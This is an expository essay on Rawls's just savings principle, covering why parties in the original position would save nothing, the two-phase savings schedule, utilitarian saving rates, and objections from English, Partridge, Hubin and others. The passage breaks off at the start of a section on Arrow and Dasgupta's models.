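# Rawls's just savings principle and duties to later generations who cannot reciprocate

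## Rawls's social contract and the problem of later generations

The just savings principle concerns what each generation must save for its successors as a matter of justice. It comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Rawls reworked the passage on saving for the revised edition (1999). In Rawls's sense, a generation saves when it consumes less than it could and leaves behind machinery, schools, skills and knowledge. He held that each generation owes its successors enough of this to keep just institutions going.

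The duty to later generations is puzzling because they cannot reciprocate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people who never live at the same time do not cooperate or trade, and that only the earlier people have power over the later ones. For example, the living can limit the options of people born three centuries from now. Present choices also determine who those later people will be. Overlapping generations are an easier case, since grandparents and grandchildren can do things for each other. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) makes this point, then follows the usual practice of asking about generations that never coexist.

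Rawls thought the living owe something to later generations, even though later generations cannot repay them. He could not dismiss the problem this raises, because reciprocity is close to the center of his theory. If justice is about returning benefits, it is hard to see how anyone could owe anything to people who cannot return them.

### Fair cooperation, and what makes it fair

Rawls starts from the idea that people live better by working together than they would alone, but each would rather have a larger share of the results than a smaller one. They therefore need principles for dividing those results. The social contract tradition treats political principles as the terms of an agreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts two older versions of it. Hobbes argued that rational people without a government would all authorize one person to hold absolute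 power. Locke thought a constitution was legitimate only if people could have agreed to it from a position of equal right. Rawls built on Locke, Rousseau and Kant. His contract is hypothetical and consists of what people would agree to under fair conditions. He wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, the doctrine that institutions should produce the most welfare overall, because utilitarianism lets some people's gains make up for other people's losses.

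In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls describes society as a scheme in which free and equal citizens cooperate on fair terms from one generation to the next, so his account includes later generations from the start. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, counts this idea among the reasons the theory needs a savings principle.

Rawls held that fair cooperation is based on reciprocity, which he placed between mutual advantage and impartiality in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). An arrangement is to everyone's mutual advantage if each person gains compared with their present position, however they came to be there. Impartial people, in Rawls's sense, are altruistic and will accept losses for the general good. Reciprocity requires that everyone who does their part benefits compared with a fair starting point, which for Rawls is equal division.

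An example that Rawls took from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite shows why the starting point matters. Two musicians, Matthew and Luke, have to divide up their playing time. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather have both of them playing at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and would prefer silence to both playing at once. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew twenty-six evenings to Luke's seventeen, because failing to agree would be worse for Luke than for Matthew. The arrangement is mutually advantageous, since both do better than they would without a deal. Rawls thought it was clearly wrong, because Matthew gets the extra evenings through his power to disturb Luke, which has nothing to do with justice.

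People of the distant future can neither threaten the living nor offer them anything in return, so on a pure mutual-advantage view the living owe them nothing. On an impartial view their interests clearly count, but the view may demand too much. Rawls complained that utilitarians could end up asking poor early generations for heavy sacrifices so that richer later ones can be richer still. Someone who, like Rawls, accepts neither view has real difficulty explaining what the living owe to later generations.

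### The original position

Rawls worked out fair terms using the original position, an imagined situation in which parties agree on principles of justice for their society. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society, talents, values or attitude to risk. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to, but they do know general facts, such as the laws of economics and psychology. Since no party can tell which principles would favor them, they have nothing to bargain over, and an argument that convinces one convinces them all. Rawls remarks that the agreement can therefore be viewed from the standpoint of one person picked at random.

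The parties are also mutually disinterested. Each seeks the best terms for itself and takes no interest in how the others fare. Rawls compares them to players who want as many points as they can get and don't care about anyone else's score. He denied that this makes the theory egoistic, since the parties are only a device, and real citizens who live by the resulting principles may care about one another. Disinterest behind a veil of ignorance also has much the same effect as benevolence, because a party that might turn out to be anyone has to consider everyone's interests. Rawls preferred it to writing benevolence into the parties because it assumes less, and he did not want justice to depend on people's affection for each other.

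The parties measure their gains in primary goods, the things any citizen presumably wants: liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. A party that does not know whether it will be a monk or a banker can still prefer more of these goods to less, since it does not have to use the surplus.

Rawls also assumes strict compliance, meaning that everyone in every generation follows the principles chosen. The parties can rely on each other, so they compare principles by what would happen if people kept to them. They choose only once, their agreement is permanent, and people in any generation must be able to understand it.

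The parties also know that their society is in the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. Rawls took the idea from Hume and usually shortened it to two conditions: goods are moderately scarce, and people make conflicting claims on them. His full list also includes that people live at the same time in the same territory, and that they are similar enough in power that no one can dominate the rest. Generations centuries apart meet neither of these two further conditions. Picchio notes that this seems to put saving outside the circumstances of justice. Rawls did not accept that conclusion. He gives the rate of saving and the conservation of natural resources as examples of questions of justice between generations, and they are part of his reason for not letting the parties know which generation they belong to.

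Rawls argues that the parties in this position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second, which covers social and economic inequalities, requires fair equality of opportunity, so that people with similar abilities and motivation have similar prospects whatever class they were born into. It also includes the difference principle, on which economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. The parties reach the difference principle by starting from equality, since none can expect more than an equal share and none has a reason to take less. Some inequalities might leave everyone better off, and the parties have no reason to forbid those. But because equality is the fallback, whoever gains least from an inequality can in effect veto it.

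Rawls ranks his principles in order of priority. Once a society can secure the basic liberties, it may not trade them for economic gains, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. Picchio places the just savings principle after liberty and opportunity but before the difference principle, so a society may not raise the incomes of its poorest members now by running down institutions that later people will need. This ranking assumes that the parties have adopted a savings principle, which they so far have no reason to do.

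### Why the parties save nothing

Hiding a party's identity normally keeps it from rigging the principles in its own favor. Rawls conceded that there is one case in which this fails, and the case is saving. The argument goes like this:

1. The parties all belong to the same generation. They know this, although they don't know which generation it is.
2. Earlier generations have either saved or not saved.
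3. Nothing the parties choose now can change what earlier generations did.
4. Saving costs the generation that does it, because what it saves it cannot consume.
5. Later generations can give nothing back.
6. Each party wants as many primary goods as it can get and takes no interest in anyone else, later generations included.

So the parties agree that nobody has a duty to save for posterity.

The veil of ignorance doesn't give the parties a reason to save, as an invented example shows. Suppose their generation can produce 100 units of goods if its ancestors saved and 40 if they didn't, and a proposed savings rule would require it to save 10. Under the rule, the generation would keep 90 units instead of 100 if its ancestors saved, and 30 instead of 40 if they didn't. The parties don't know which situation they are in, but refusing to save leaves them 10 units better off either way.

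A party deciding whether landowners should have special legal privileges might turn out to be a tenant, so it can protect itself by voting against the privileges. It cannot protect itself in this way when voting on saving. If it turns out to belong to a poor generation whose ancestors squandered everything, having voted for a savings rule will not have made it any richer.

Brandstedt likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is partly right, because not saving is the better choice for the parties whatever anyone else does. But two prisoners can hurt each other, so each has something to gain from a binding deal, while a generation that squanders its inheritance harms only later generations, who cannot harm it in return.

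Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, derives this result from only two of Rawls's stipulations, that the parties seek primary goods for themselves and that they know they belong to the same generation. The difference principle gives no reason to save either. As Rawls points out, later people cannot improve the lot of the worst-off people in the first generation, so if the principle implies anything here, it implies no saving at all.

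Rawls took this result as a sign that he had set up the original position wrongly, not as a discovery that justice requires no saving. He was open about working backwards from the conclusion he wanted: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." This is less suspicious than it sounds, because the original position is supposed to represent the conditions that people on reflection find fair, and if it allows one generation to consume everything, it has presumably left out one of those conditions. But working backwards also makes it easy to adjust the model until it gives the right answer, and Brandstedt insists that a change needs some justification beyond producing that answer. He also argues that an actual society could fail in the same way as the model. Its members could reason together by a procedure that seems fair to all of them and decide to leave nothing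 behind. Rawls saw the same danger in democracies, where an electorate can do irreversible damage to later generations, who are not there to object.

### One generation, or everyone who will ever live

The argument's most obvious target for attack is its first step, the assumption that the parties all belong to one generation. Rawls called this stipulation "present time of entry" and considered two alternatives, an assembly of everyone who will ever live and an assembly of everyone who could ever live.

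Rawls accepted that an assembly with representatives of all actual generations would solve the saving problem, because the veil of ignorance would then be enough and he would not need to change his assumptions about the parties' motives. The rule they chose would bind earlier generations as well as a party's own, so a party that voted against saving would risk belonging to a generation that had inherited nothing. He still rejected the idea, writing in 1971 that such an assembly would "stretch fantasy too far" and in the revised edition that the conception would "lack a clear sense". His positive reason was that anyone should be able to take up the point of view of the original position at any time, just by arguing under its restrictions, and reach the same principles as anyone else who does so.

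An assembly of all actual people faces a further difficulty, which Rawls did not spell out when he rejected the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that policies on saving and resources affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so affect which people come to exist. Membership in the assembly would therefore depend on the principle its members chose, and could not be settled before they chose it.

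Inviting every possible person to the meeting avoids this problem, but almost everyone represented there will never be born. Brandstedt asks how the members could accept any principle when each decision means that some of them never exist. It is also unclear what such a party would be trying to get. Primary goods are useful to people who have a life to lead, and Rawls's account of the parties' reasoning gives no way to determine how much income would make up for a lower chance of existing.

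The assembly of possible people therefore looks hopeless, or close to it. The case against the assembly of actual people is weaker, and Brandstedt reports that some philosophers, including Brian Barry and Stephen Gardiner, have found the general-assembly idea promising. In *Justice and Future Generations*, Clayton Hubin objects that Rawls drew his line in an arbitrary place. A meeting of everyone now living is also a fantasy, and if the aim is to guide intuition, a single person reasoning behind the veil would do better. On Hubin's reading, Rawls gave contemporaries actual representation and later generations only virtual representation, without making clear why. This is a fair complaint about Rawls's reasons, especially as he allowed that one person picked at random could stand in for all the parties. But the saving problem remains, because a single chooser also lives at a particular time,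 with the past already settled, and will save nothing if she cares only about her own primary goods.

Rawls kept present time of entry, so he had to change something else. He did not want to assume that the parties already have duties to their descendants, although that would have been the quickest fix, because the theory was meant to derive the duties of justice from other reasonable conditions. In 1971 he changed the parties' motives instead, and later he relied on a condition about the rule they would want their predecessors to have followed. Either way, he had to explain how much one generation owes the next and why parties who seek primary goods for themselves would agree to provide it.

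## What the just savings principle requires

In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls doubts that anyone can yet fix a precise rate at which a generation must save for its successors. But he thinks a theory can still show that some rates are too high or too low.

### A savings schedule in two phases

The principle is a savings schedule, a rule stating what fraction of its social product (everything it produces over some period) a society should save at each level of wealth. Rawls thought the fraction should be low while people are poor, because saving then means giving up things they badly need, and should rise as they get richer and saving is less of a burden. Once just institutions are firmly established, justice requires no further net saving. *Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) calls the period before this point the accumulation phase and the period after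 it, when a society only has to keep what it has, the steady-state phase.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a schedule sets net saving at 5 percent of output for a poor farming society, 10 percent for an industrializing one and 15 percent for one close to the goal. The next generation, having reached the goal, owes no net saving. So the people just short of the goal must save at the highest rate, while their slightly richer successors have the lightest duty.

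A society with zero net saving still has to replace what wears out, since net saving is what remains after replacement. If a twentieth of its buildings and machines wear out each year, it has to rebuild that much annually, and it has to train new teachers and judges as the old ones retire. Rawls says that a society in this phase meets its duty by maintaining just institutions and preserving their material base. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he mostly assumed a constant population. If the population is growing, the same schools have to serve more children, and keeping the base constant per person takes some positive net saving.

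Because skills and knowledge count as capital, a society can save by spending money on education. Rawls also lists maintaining just institutions and preserving the gains of culture as separate duties, so a generation that left its successors corrupt courts would have failed them even if it also left them excellent factories.

Rawls defines the savings rate from the standpoint of the least advantaged people in each generation. He expects them to save by accepting policies that give them less now and improve the lives of the least advantaged in later generations, not by becoming investors.

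### Enough for just institutions

The purpose of saving is to make just institutions possible and keep them going. These institutions have to secure what Rawls called the fair value of liberty, meaning roughly that poorer citizens can actually use their political rights. That takes some wealth, but he described the last stage at which a society has to save as "not one of great abundance", and average income at that stage may not be very high. He thought people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point more wealth is likely to hinder this.

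The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly reads the principle as sufficientarian. Sufficientarians think justice requires bringing people up to a threshold, rather than making them equal or as well off as possible. Rawls's threshold consists of the conditions a society needs to establish and preserve a just basic structure, his term for its main political, economic and social institutions.

Rawls took the idea of an end point for saving from John Stuart Mill, who had described a stationary state in which capital stops growing. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls says he follows Mill's view that the purpose of saving is to make a just basic structure possible. The *Restatement* adds that a theory of justice should leave room for a society in a stationary state. Rawls doesn't require such a state, so citizens may keep saving for grand projects, but they don't owe this to anyone.

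Whether justice requires endless growth depends on how one reads the difference principle. If the principle required a society to make its poorest members as rich as possible, growth could never stop, and Mill's stationary state would be unjust. Rawls denied that it requires this, although he had also called it, strictly speaking, a maximizing principle. Picchio explains the denial with three policies that give the least and most advantaged groups incomes of 3 and 3, 4 and 6, or 5 and 12. Only an extremely productive society can achieve the third, but on the maximizing reading the society must choose it. Picchio thinks that its members may settle for the second if they would rather work less, because the priority of liberty means that nobody can force them into highly productive work. On this reading, the difference principle requires only that any inequalities also benefit the poorest.

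Picchio also describes Samuel Freeman's alternative, which keeps the maximizing reading but applies it to all the primary goods. Giving workers control over their workplaces might lower everyone's income and still leave the least advantaged better off overall, because they would gain authority and self-respect. Mill's stationary state is permissible on either reading, though Picchio argues that the parties would choose a rule requiring continual growth.

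### Saving and today's poorest

In *A Theory of Justice*, the final wording of the difference principle requires that inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, "consistent with the just savings principle". Saving thus limits what a society may do for its poorest living members. Picchio points out that Rawls left the phrase out when he restated the two principles in the *Restatement*. He still said there that the savings principle holds between generations and the difference principle within them.

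An example with invented numbers shows how the constraint works. A society in the steady-state phase produces 100 units and spends 20 of them replacing worn-out equipment and keeping up its schools and courts. Its poorest group receives 12 units. The government is considering two ways of paying that group more.

| Policy | Poorest group now | Spent on upkeep | Poorest group in the next generation |
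|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the payment alone | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Pay more by cutting upkeep | 15 | 17 | 10, with failing schools and courts |
| Pay more by taxing richer people's consumption | 14 | 20 | 14 |

If only living people counted, the difference principle would favor cutting upkeep, because the poorest would then get 15. The savings principle rules this out because cutting upkeep runs down the base that just institutions need. Of the two remaining policies, the difference principle favors the tax. The poorest still get a raise, but one unit less than cutting upkeep would have given them.

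Rawls used the same reasoning to decide how high a guaranteed social minimum should be. A government can keep raising the minimum, and the taxes that pay for it, until either the society can no longer make the savings it owes or the taxes damage the economy so much that the poorest become worse off. At that point the minimum is as high as justice requires.

Rawls ranks basic liberties and fair opportunity above saving, so they limit how a society may save. A government may not assign people to the most productive jobs, or suspend elections so that nobody can vote against austerity, even if doing so might build up capital faster.

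Rawls discusses a harder case from John Maynard Keynes. Keynes thought that the huge accumulation of capital before the First World War could never have happened in a society that divided wealth equally. The money went to newly rich people who preferred investing it to spending it, and living standards rose steadily as a result. Rawls observes that these inequalities also violated fair equality of opportunity. He thought one could defend them only by showing that the workers of the time would have been even worse off under any arrangement that was really available, not by pointing to the prosperity of the workers' great-grandchildren.

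Rawls admitted that this strict ranking may not apply for much of a society's history, especially early on. Where it doesn't, he substituted a looser rule, under which a society distributes all primary goods, including liberties, equally unless an unequal distribution benefits the least favored. This weakens the protection of liberty in poor societies, where governments have the most reason to force people to save. But the looser rule still doesn't let governments impose hardship on the poor merely to make later generations richer.

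### How much a utilitarian would save

Rawls wanted an upper limit on saving because he thought utilitarianism lacked a reasonable one. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey worked out how much a society should save to produce the most welfare over time. Mogensen explains that if future welfare counts as much as present welfare, then on suitable simplifying assumptions the present generation has to save the vast majority of what it produces. He cites a model by Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy is to set aside at least two thirds of output for future people. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation.

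A standard textbook model, which may differ from Arrow's, shows where such a figure can come from. Let capital earn a constant return *r*, and let society save a fraction *s* of its output. Output and consumption then grow at the rate *sr*. One unit saved today becomes more units later, increasing at the rate *r*. But later people are richer, so each extra unit does them less good. Let *η* be the percentage by which an extra unit loses value when consumption rises by 1 percent. The value of a unit then falls at the rate *ηsr*. A utilitarian keeps saving until these two effects balance:

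*r* = *ηsr*, and therefore *s* = 1/*η*.

If *η* is 1.5, society should save two thirds of its output, and if *η* is 2, it should save half. In this model, the fraction doesn't depend on the return on capital or the level of wealth, so a poor society has to save the same fraction as a rich one, whereas Rawls's schedule lets the poor save less. A society in this model also never reaches a point where it has saved enough.

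Economists can lower the required rate of saving by giving future welfare less weight. If they discount welfare at a rate *δ* simply because it comes later, the formula becomes *s* = (*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*). With a return of 5 percent, *δ* at 2 percent and *η* at 1.5, the required rate drops from about 67 percent to 40 percent.

Rawls rejected pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it happens later. He accepted discounting for uncertainty and the use of interest rates to ration investment funds. Discount rates usually reflect more than pure time preference. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, notes that they partly express concerns about fairness between generations and partly expectations about returns and growth. Rawls thought pure time preference lets the living exploit their position in time.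 It is also arbitrary, because people in the future could just as well discount the present. He called its use to lower the utilitarian savings rate ad hoc, since a theory that needs an otherwise unjustified discount to avoid absurd demands is probably wrong.

Rawls thought utilitarians were mistaken to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Under his just savings principle, the duty to save ends once just institutions are secure, however much later generations could gain from further saving.

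This difference concerns when saving may stop more than how much a society must save before then. A society far from the goal might have to save for many generations, and Rawls gives no figure to compare with Arrow's two thirds. He says only that the rate should presumably be lower for the poor.

### Leaving more or less than one inherited

Rawls treats saving beyond the steady state as optional, but Gaspart and Gosseries argue that Rawlsians should in principle consider it unfair. They don't think Rawls needs a separate savings principle, since the priority of equal liberty can support the accumulation phase and the difference principle can govern the steady state. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, counts against both saving and dissaving (leaving successors less than one inherited) in the steady state.

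A numerical example shows why saving would be unfair. Suppose the poorest people in every generation of a steady-state society have 20 units each. One generation then invests more, leaving its own poorest with 19 and the poorest in every later generation with 22. The worst-off people under this plan have 19, whereas without it nobody would have less than 20. Dissaving would also be unfair, because it would push the poorest people in a later generation below 20. Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions in which growth is compatible with maximin. A plausible one would be an invention that raises later incomes without making people who are poor now worse off.

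Their conclusion is convincing when the poorest have to pay for public investment that justice doesn't require. Rawls's permission to save for grand projects looks too generous if a majority can build monuments at the expense of people who have the least. It is harder to see what is wrong with private saving by people who have no more than their fair share. Once the tax system satisfies the difference principle, they may spend what is left on themselves, so it would be odd if they could buy a boat but not endow a university. For public projects that justice doesn't require, Rawls imagined a separate representative body in which citizens vote according to their interests and fund a project only if they can agree on the taxes. He doesn't mention this body when he discusses saving, but it would give the poorest some protection if each group's consent were necessary.

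A different problem is whether a society with more capital than it needs may dissave. Suppose 100 units of capital are enough to support just institutions, and a generation inherits 130. May it consume 20 and leave 110? It may if its only duty is to preserve the material base of just institutions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Rawls also wanted people in the steady state to leave at least the equivalent of what they received, and on that view they must leave 130. Rawls does say that each generation passes on a fair equivalent in real capital, but he immediately adds that the savings principle defines what is equivalent, so the phrase can't settle what the principle requires.

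In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries classifies theories by how they treat saving and dissaving, each of which a theory may prohibit, permit or require. He also contrasts egalitarian views with sufficientarian ones. If Rawls's theory were purely sufficientarian, it would permit the generation in the example to use up its surplus. An egalitarian version would have to justify leaving that generation better off than its successors, and being born first is a weak justification.

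### Why poor generations should save for richer ones

During the accumulation phase, poor people make sacrifices for people who will be richer than they are. The difference principle forbids such sacrifices among the living. Steven Wall, in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2017), argues that this is a serious and mostly unappreciated problem for Rawls. Wall thinks the reasons behind the savings principle are prioritarian. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off, but lets a large enough gain for the better off outweigh a small loss for the worse off.

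Suppose a gain to a poor person counts twice as much as the same gain to a rich one. If a poor generation gives up 1 unit and a richer one gains 5, the loss counts as 2 and the gain as 5, so the saving is justified. But the same weighting would justify taking 1 unit from the poorest people alive today to give 5 to their richer neighbors. Wall concludes that the foundations of the savings principle give us a reason to replace the difference principle with something less egalitarian. He thinks Rawls can avoid this conclusion only if prioritarian justice itself requires the difference principle, given certain facts.

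Picchio replies that the difference principle only superficially resembles prioritarianism, because it is based on reciprocity. That may be true of the difference principle, but it doesn't explain why the poor should save, since reciprocity seems to be missing between generations.

A better reply is that, in Rawls's theory, poor generations save so that later people can have just institutions and effective liberties, which he ranks above income. He never asks them to save merely so that later people can be richer, so he doesn't require the trade that troubles Wall, income for the poor against income for the rich. The difficulty remains, though, because the people who make the sacrifice still aren't the people who enjoy the liberties. Rawls needs some other argument for imposing this sacrifice on them, and he can't get it from the difference principle.

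Daniel Attas would extend the difference principle itself across time, as the title of his chapter *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* indicates. The first generation poses a problem because it inherits nothing and so seems to lose from any saving. According to Picchio, Attas regards this loss as part of the move from an unjust arrangement without saving to a just one with it. If so, the loss is a problem for the theory of how unjust societies should reform, and the principles for a just society need not account for it.

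If we set the first generation aside in this way, a difference principle covering all generations can favor saving. When the poorest would have 2 units in every generation if nobody saved and 3 if everybody did, saving improves the worst-off position. Picchio objects that just institutions aren't secure until the steady state, so by Attas's reasoning the whole accumulation phase would count as transition, although saving is supposed to be a problem that a just society faces. A principle of this kind would also lose the modest stopping point that made Rawls's principle attractive. If still more saving would give the poorest 4 units in every generation, the principle would favor that too, even if just institutions were already secure at 3.

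### Natural resources

According to Picchio, Clayton Hubin was the first to point out, in *Justice and Future Generations*, that Rawls neglects the conservation of natural resources. Rawls's principle sets the fraction of its product that a society should save, but not how much oil a generation may burn or how many fish it may catch.

Nonrenewable resources also don't fit the two phases. Early generations have less capital than later ones, so it makes sense to require less of them. But the first people able to extract oil have all of it, and everyone afterwards has less. A rule that requires less of early generations because they are poor could let them use up resources that nobody can replace.

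Rawls could answer that the material base is what matters, whatever it consists of. A country that burns its oil and spends the proceeds on schools and power stations may leave its successors just as able to run a decent society. This answer is good where people can make a substitute for what they have used, but poor for fertile soil or a stable climate if nothing we can build would do the same job. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that later people might adapt to such losses if they have the technology and can afford to use it.

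The purpose of Rawls's principle helps him more here than the savings schedule does. If a generation owes its successors the conditions for just institutions, it must conserve any resource those institutions require, and presumably also protect them against catastrophe, even when its net saving is high enough. But he would have to state that duty separately, because a generation could save 15 percent of its output every year and still leave its successors without enough water.

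## Parties who care about their descendants

Rawls's first remedy, in 1971, was to assume that each party cares about at least some people in the next generation and so has a reason to save for them.

### How concern for children leads to saving

Rawls describes the parties as standing for "continuing lines of claims", like trustees of an institution that outlives its officers. He usually pictures them as heads of families whose goodwill need extend over only two generations. He also assumes that someone in the present generation cares about each person in the next, and that different parties care about different people, so families still make competing claims.

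Assuming that the parties care about their descendants changes how they vote on saving. Suppose again that a generation has to decide whether to save 10 units, which would grow to 15 by the time its children can use them. A party that cares only about itself counts only the loss of 10. If it values a unit for its child at 0.9 of a unit for itself, it also counts a gain of 13.5, and it votes for the savings rule. It still can't change what its ancestors did, but its reason for saving no longer depends on them.

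Rawls then has to get from one pair of generations to all of them:

1. Each party cares about someone in the next generation, but does not know who that person will be or how well off.
2. It therefore wants a rule that protects anyone in the next generation.
3. Principles of justice hold for every generation, so the next one has to follow the same rule, and it cares about the one after it.
4. Concern between neighbors in time therefore overlaps along the whole series, although nobody need care about people a thousand years away.

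In section 44, Rawls describes how the parties find the rate of saving. They imagine themselves as fathers and work out what to set aside for their sons by asking what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers. When the two estimates balance at each level of wealth, the parties have their savings schedule.

### Does the premise contain the conclusion?

An obvious objection is that Rawls gets a duty to later people out of the original position because he put concern for them into it. He had refused to assume that the parties already have duties to their descendants, and assuming that they love their descendants seems to be much the same shortcut. Jane English, who had studied with Rawls, objected in *Justice Between Generations* (1977) that he was abandoning his own policy of assuming as little as possible about people's feelings. Partridge, in *Rawls and Posterity*, found the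 conflict within three consecutive paragraphs of Rawls's book. Rawls writes in the first that it is essential that each party care about someone in the next generation, in the second that a conception of justice should not presuppose extensive ties of natural sentiment, and in the third that his account involves no particular theory of human motivation.

The complaint that Rawls assumes what he sets out to prove is only partly right. Each party cares about one or two people, but the principle they choose protects everyone in the next generation, including people whom nobody loves. The veil of ignorance turns the parties' limited concern into a general principle, much as it turns self-interest into fair terms among contemporaries.

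This also answers one of Partridge's examples. He imagines a land baron who acquires vast estates for the sole use of his descendants, and he thinks heads of families would choose a savings policy that allowed this. But a party behind the veil doesn't know whether its own family would own the estates or be excluded from them, so it has good reason to reject such a policy.

A deeper version of the complaint is that the duty to save depends on the wishes of living people rather than on any claim later people have. Forster (2019), in *Rawlsian Justice*, quotes Brian Barry's observation that Rawls treats later generations much as a theory limited to the circumstances of justice treats children. Children cannot bargain, so such a theory protects them through adults who take an interest in them. Under the family-line assumption, later people are likewise protected because somebody alive now wants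 them to be, and without that wish the parties would have no reason to save. Forster adds that later people are even more exposed than children, who may one day have power over their parents.

### Childless adults and neglected children

English pointed out that some people have no children to save for, and that some children have no family to save for them. Partridge develops both points. Some people become parents by accident and dislike the role, so it is false that everyone in the next generation has someone who cares about them. Others stay childless because they worry about posterity, for instance because they carry a genetic defect or fear overpopulation. If the parties represent heads of families, it is unclear who represents the childless, or why the childless should pay taxes under a rule that other people chose for the sake of their own children. Partridge concludes that Rawls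 lets one group's interest shape the choice, and so breaks his own formal requirements that principles be general and apply to everyone.

Rawls answers part of this objection. He says we need not think of the parties as heads of families, and since the parties are only a device, they need not resemble the citizens they represent. A childless citizen's representative does not know that the citizen is childless.

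As a description of people, the assumption that they care about their descendants is plausible but not quite true. That does no harm if the assumption is only a stipulation about imaginary parties, but then Rawls can no longer defend it as a modest fact about human beings. He needs another reason for building the parties this way, and the one he most needed to avoid is that it produces the right answer.

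### How much concern, and how far ahead

English also objected that the assumption doesn't say how strongly the parties care. They might be willing to starve to send their children to college, or only to put up with a cheaper car. In the example above, a party votes to save if it values each of its child's units at 0.9 of one of its own. At 0.6, the child's 15 units count for only 9, and the party votes against saving. Whether there is a duty to save at all, as well as how much to save, therefore depends on a number that Rawls never supplies.

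Even a number for how much the parties care about their descendants wouldn't settle how much they save, because people can care in different ways. In *Intertemporal Justice*, a page on the HET Website (a site on the history of economics), a father shares a cake with his son. Each slice gives either of them 100 units of enjoyment, but the father thinks his son gets only 80. If he wants the largest total, he keeps more for himself. If he wants them to be equally well off, his mistake makes him more generous, and he gives his son about 5.6 of ten slices.

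Rawls's example of fathers and sons gives a partial answer, since what I would claim from my father limits what I can refuse my son. This is a good test, but family feeling contributes very little to it. A party that asks what it could fairly claim is already reasoning about fairness between generations, and love for its children alone would not give it a definite answer.

Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, argues that the assumption also fails because it covers too few generations. It seems arbitrary to let the parties care about their families but not their clubs and churches, or about two generations but not three. The more serious problem is that parties who care about their children and perhaps their grandchildren would agree to save only for those two generations. Rawls's own argument against saving then applies to every generation after that, since the parties do best for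 themselves and those they love by saving nothing more.

Suppose each generation produces toxic waste and can bury it in cheap containers that last a hundred years or in expensive ones that last ten thousand. A rule that protects only children and grandchildren permits the cheap containers. Even if every generation follows the rule, every generation from the fifth onward lives with leaks from its ancestors' waste. The problem is harder to see with machines, schools and other ordinary capital, because children pass such capital on to later generations. Hubin notes that it is easier to see with natural resources, which must be conserved rather than built up.

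A defender will say that concern for one's children extends to all later generations. My children will love their own children, so if I look after my children's interests, I have to look after my grandchildren's too, and so on. Hubin sees much merit in this argument but thinks Rawls can't use it. If the parties may act on the interests their children will have in real life, they should also be able to act on their own real-life interests, which include their children's welfare. Mutually disinterested parties would then already have a reason to save, and the special assumption that they care about their descendants would be unnecessary. I find it hard to see a way out of this for Rawls. He could say that the parties want only primary goods for their children, but then their concern would not extend to their grandchildren.

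### Looking for a better motive

In Hubin's own account, the parties remain mutually disinterested but know, as a general fact of psychology, that people tend to treat their children's interests as their own. If a party accepts a savings rule and turns out to have no children, or none it cares about, it loses relatively little. If it refuses the rule and turns out to have children it loves, its extra consumption will be poor consolation for leaving them a ruined environment. Each party therefore agrees to treat the next generation's interests like those of living people, except where doing so would cause severe hardship now.

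Hubin accepts that this makes the duty one of justice *regarding* later people, not one owed *to* them. On his view, someone who spoils the earth wrongs living parents, who have a claim that their children be provided for. Distant generations are covered only by beneficence, a general duty to promote human happiness, because people don't in fact identify with remote descendants. Hubin is more candid than Rawls, but he seems to pick out the wrong victim. If one generation poisons the water that the next must drink, the people who drink it have the main complaint, even if their parents never cared about them.

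Partridge instead looks for a wider concern. He thinks Rawls was right to want a motive, because people have to keep to the principle in practice. Later generations can't punish an earlier one for cheating them, so the parties need some assurance that people will comply. The motive has to be one that people in every period have, whether or not they are parents, and it mustn't favor particular individuals. Partridge also wants it to rest on a primary good, so that mutually disinterested parties could act on it.

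Partridge proposes a need for what he calls self-transcending concern, which means caring about causes, places, institutions or ideals that one hopes will outlast one's own life. He argues that when something matters to people, they come to see it as important in itself and so want it to survive them. For example, people who know that they will die leave bequests and endow prizes. He also draws on George Herbert Mead and John Dewey, who held that a self develops only through dealings with others. He claims that people who care about nothing beyond themselves suffer from alienation, and observes that Rawls describes the loss of self-respect in almost the same terms, as a state in which nothing seems worth doing.

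Partridge bases his argument on self-respect, which Rawls counted as perhaps the most important primary good. Each party wants self-respect for itself, so it wants a life attached to things that last, and it therefore wants those things to have a future. Behind the veil, the parties can't know which things these will be, but they can protect the conditions that nearly all of them need, such as resources, liberties and just institutions. Partridge's draft principle requires people to secure these conditions for future generations as far as the rights of the living allow. Besides saving, it covers studying the long-range effects of policies, avoiding harmful ones and looking after ecosystems.

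Partridge's argument is a real improvement. It includes the childless, doesn't stop at the second generation and keeps the parties mutually disinterested. The psychology is less secure, and Partridge himself calls his survey of it impressionistic. Even if the psychology is correct, a person who needs to care about something lasting doesn't need everything to last. Someone can give their life to a cathedral or a football club and never think about conserving topsoil. Self-respect may require only that I *believe* my cause will survive, in which case a generation could enjoy the benefit without doing the saving that survival requires. Partridge also leaves the savings rate as open as Rawls did.

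### The economists' test

Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, and Partha Dasgupta, in 1974, both economists, modeled the assumption soon after Rawls published it. Each supposed that a generation cares about its own consumption and that of its near descendants, and then applied maximin across generations. Maximin requires no saving when generations care only about themselves, which raised the question of what it would require if they also cared about their children.

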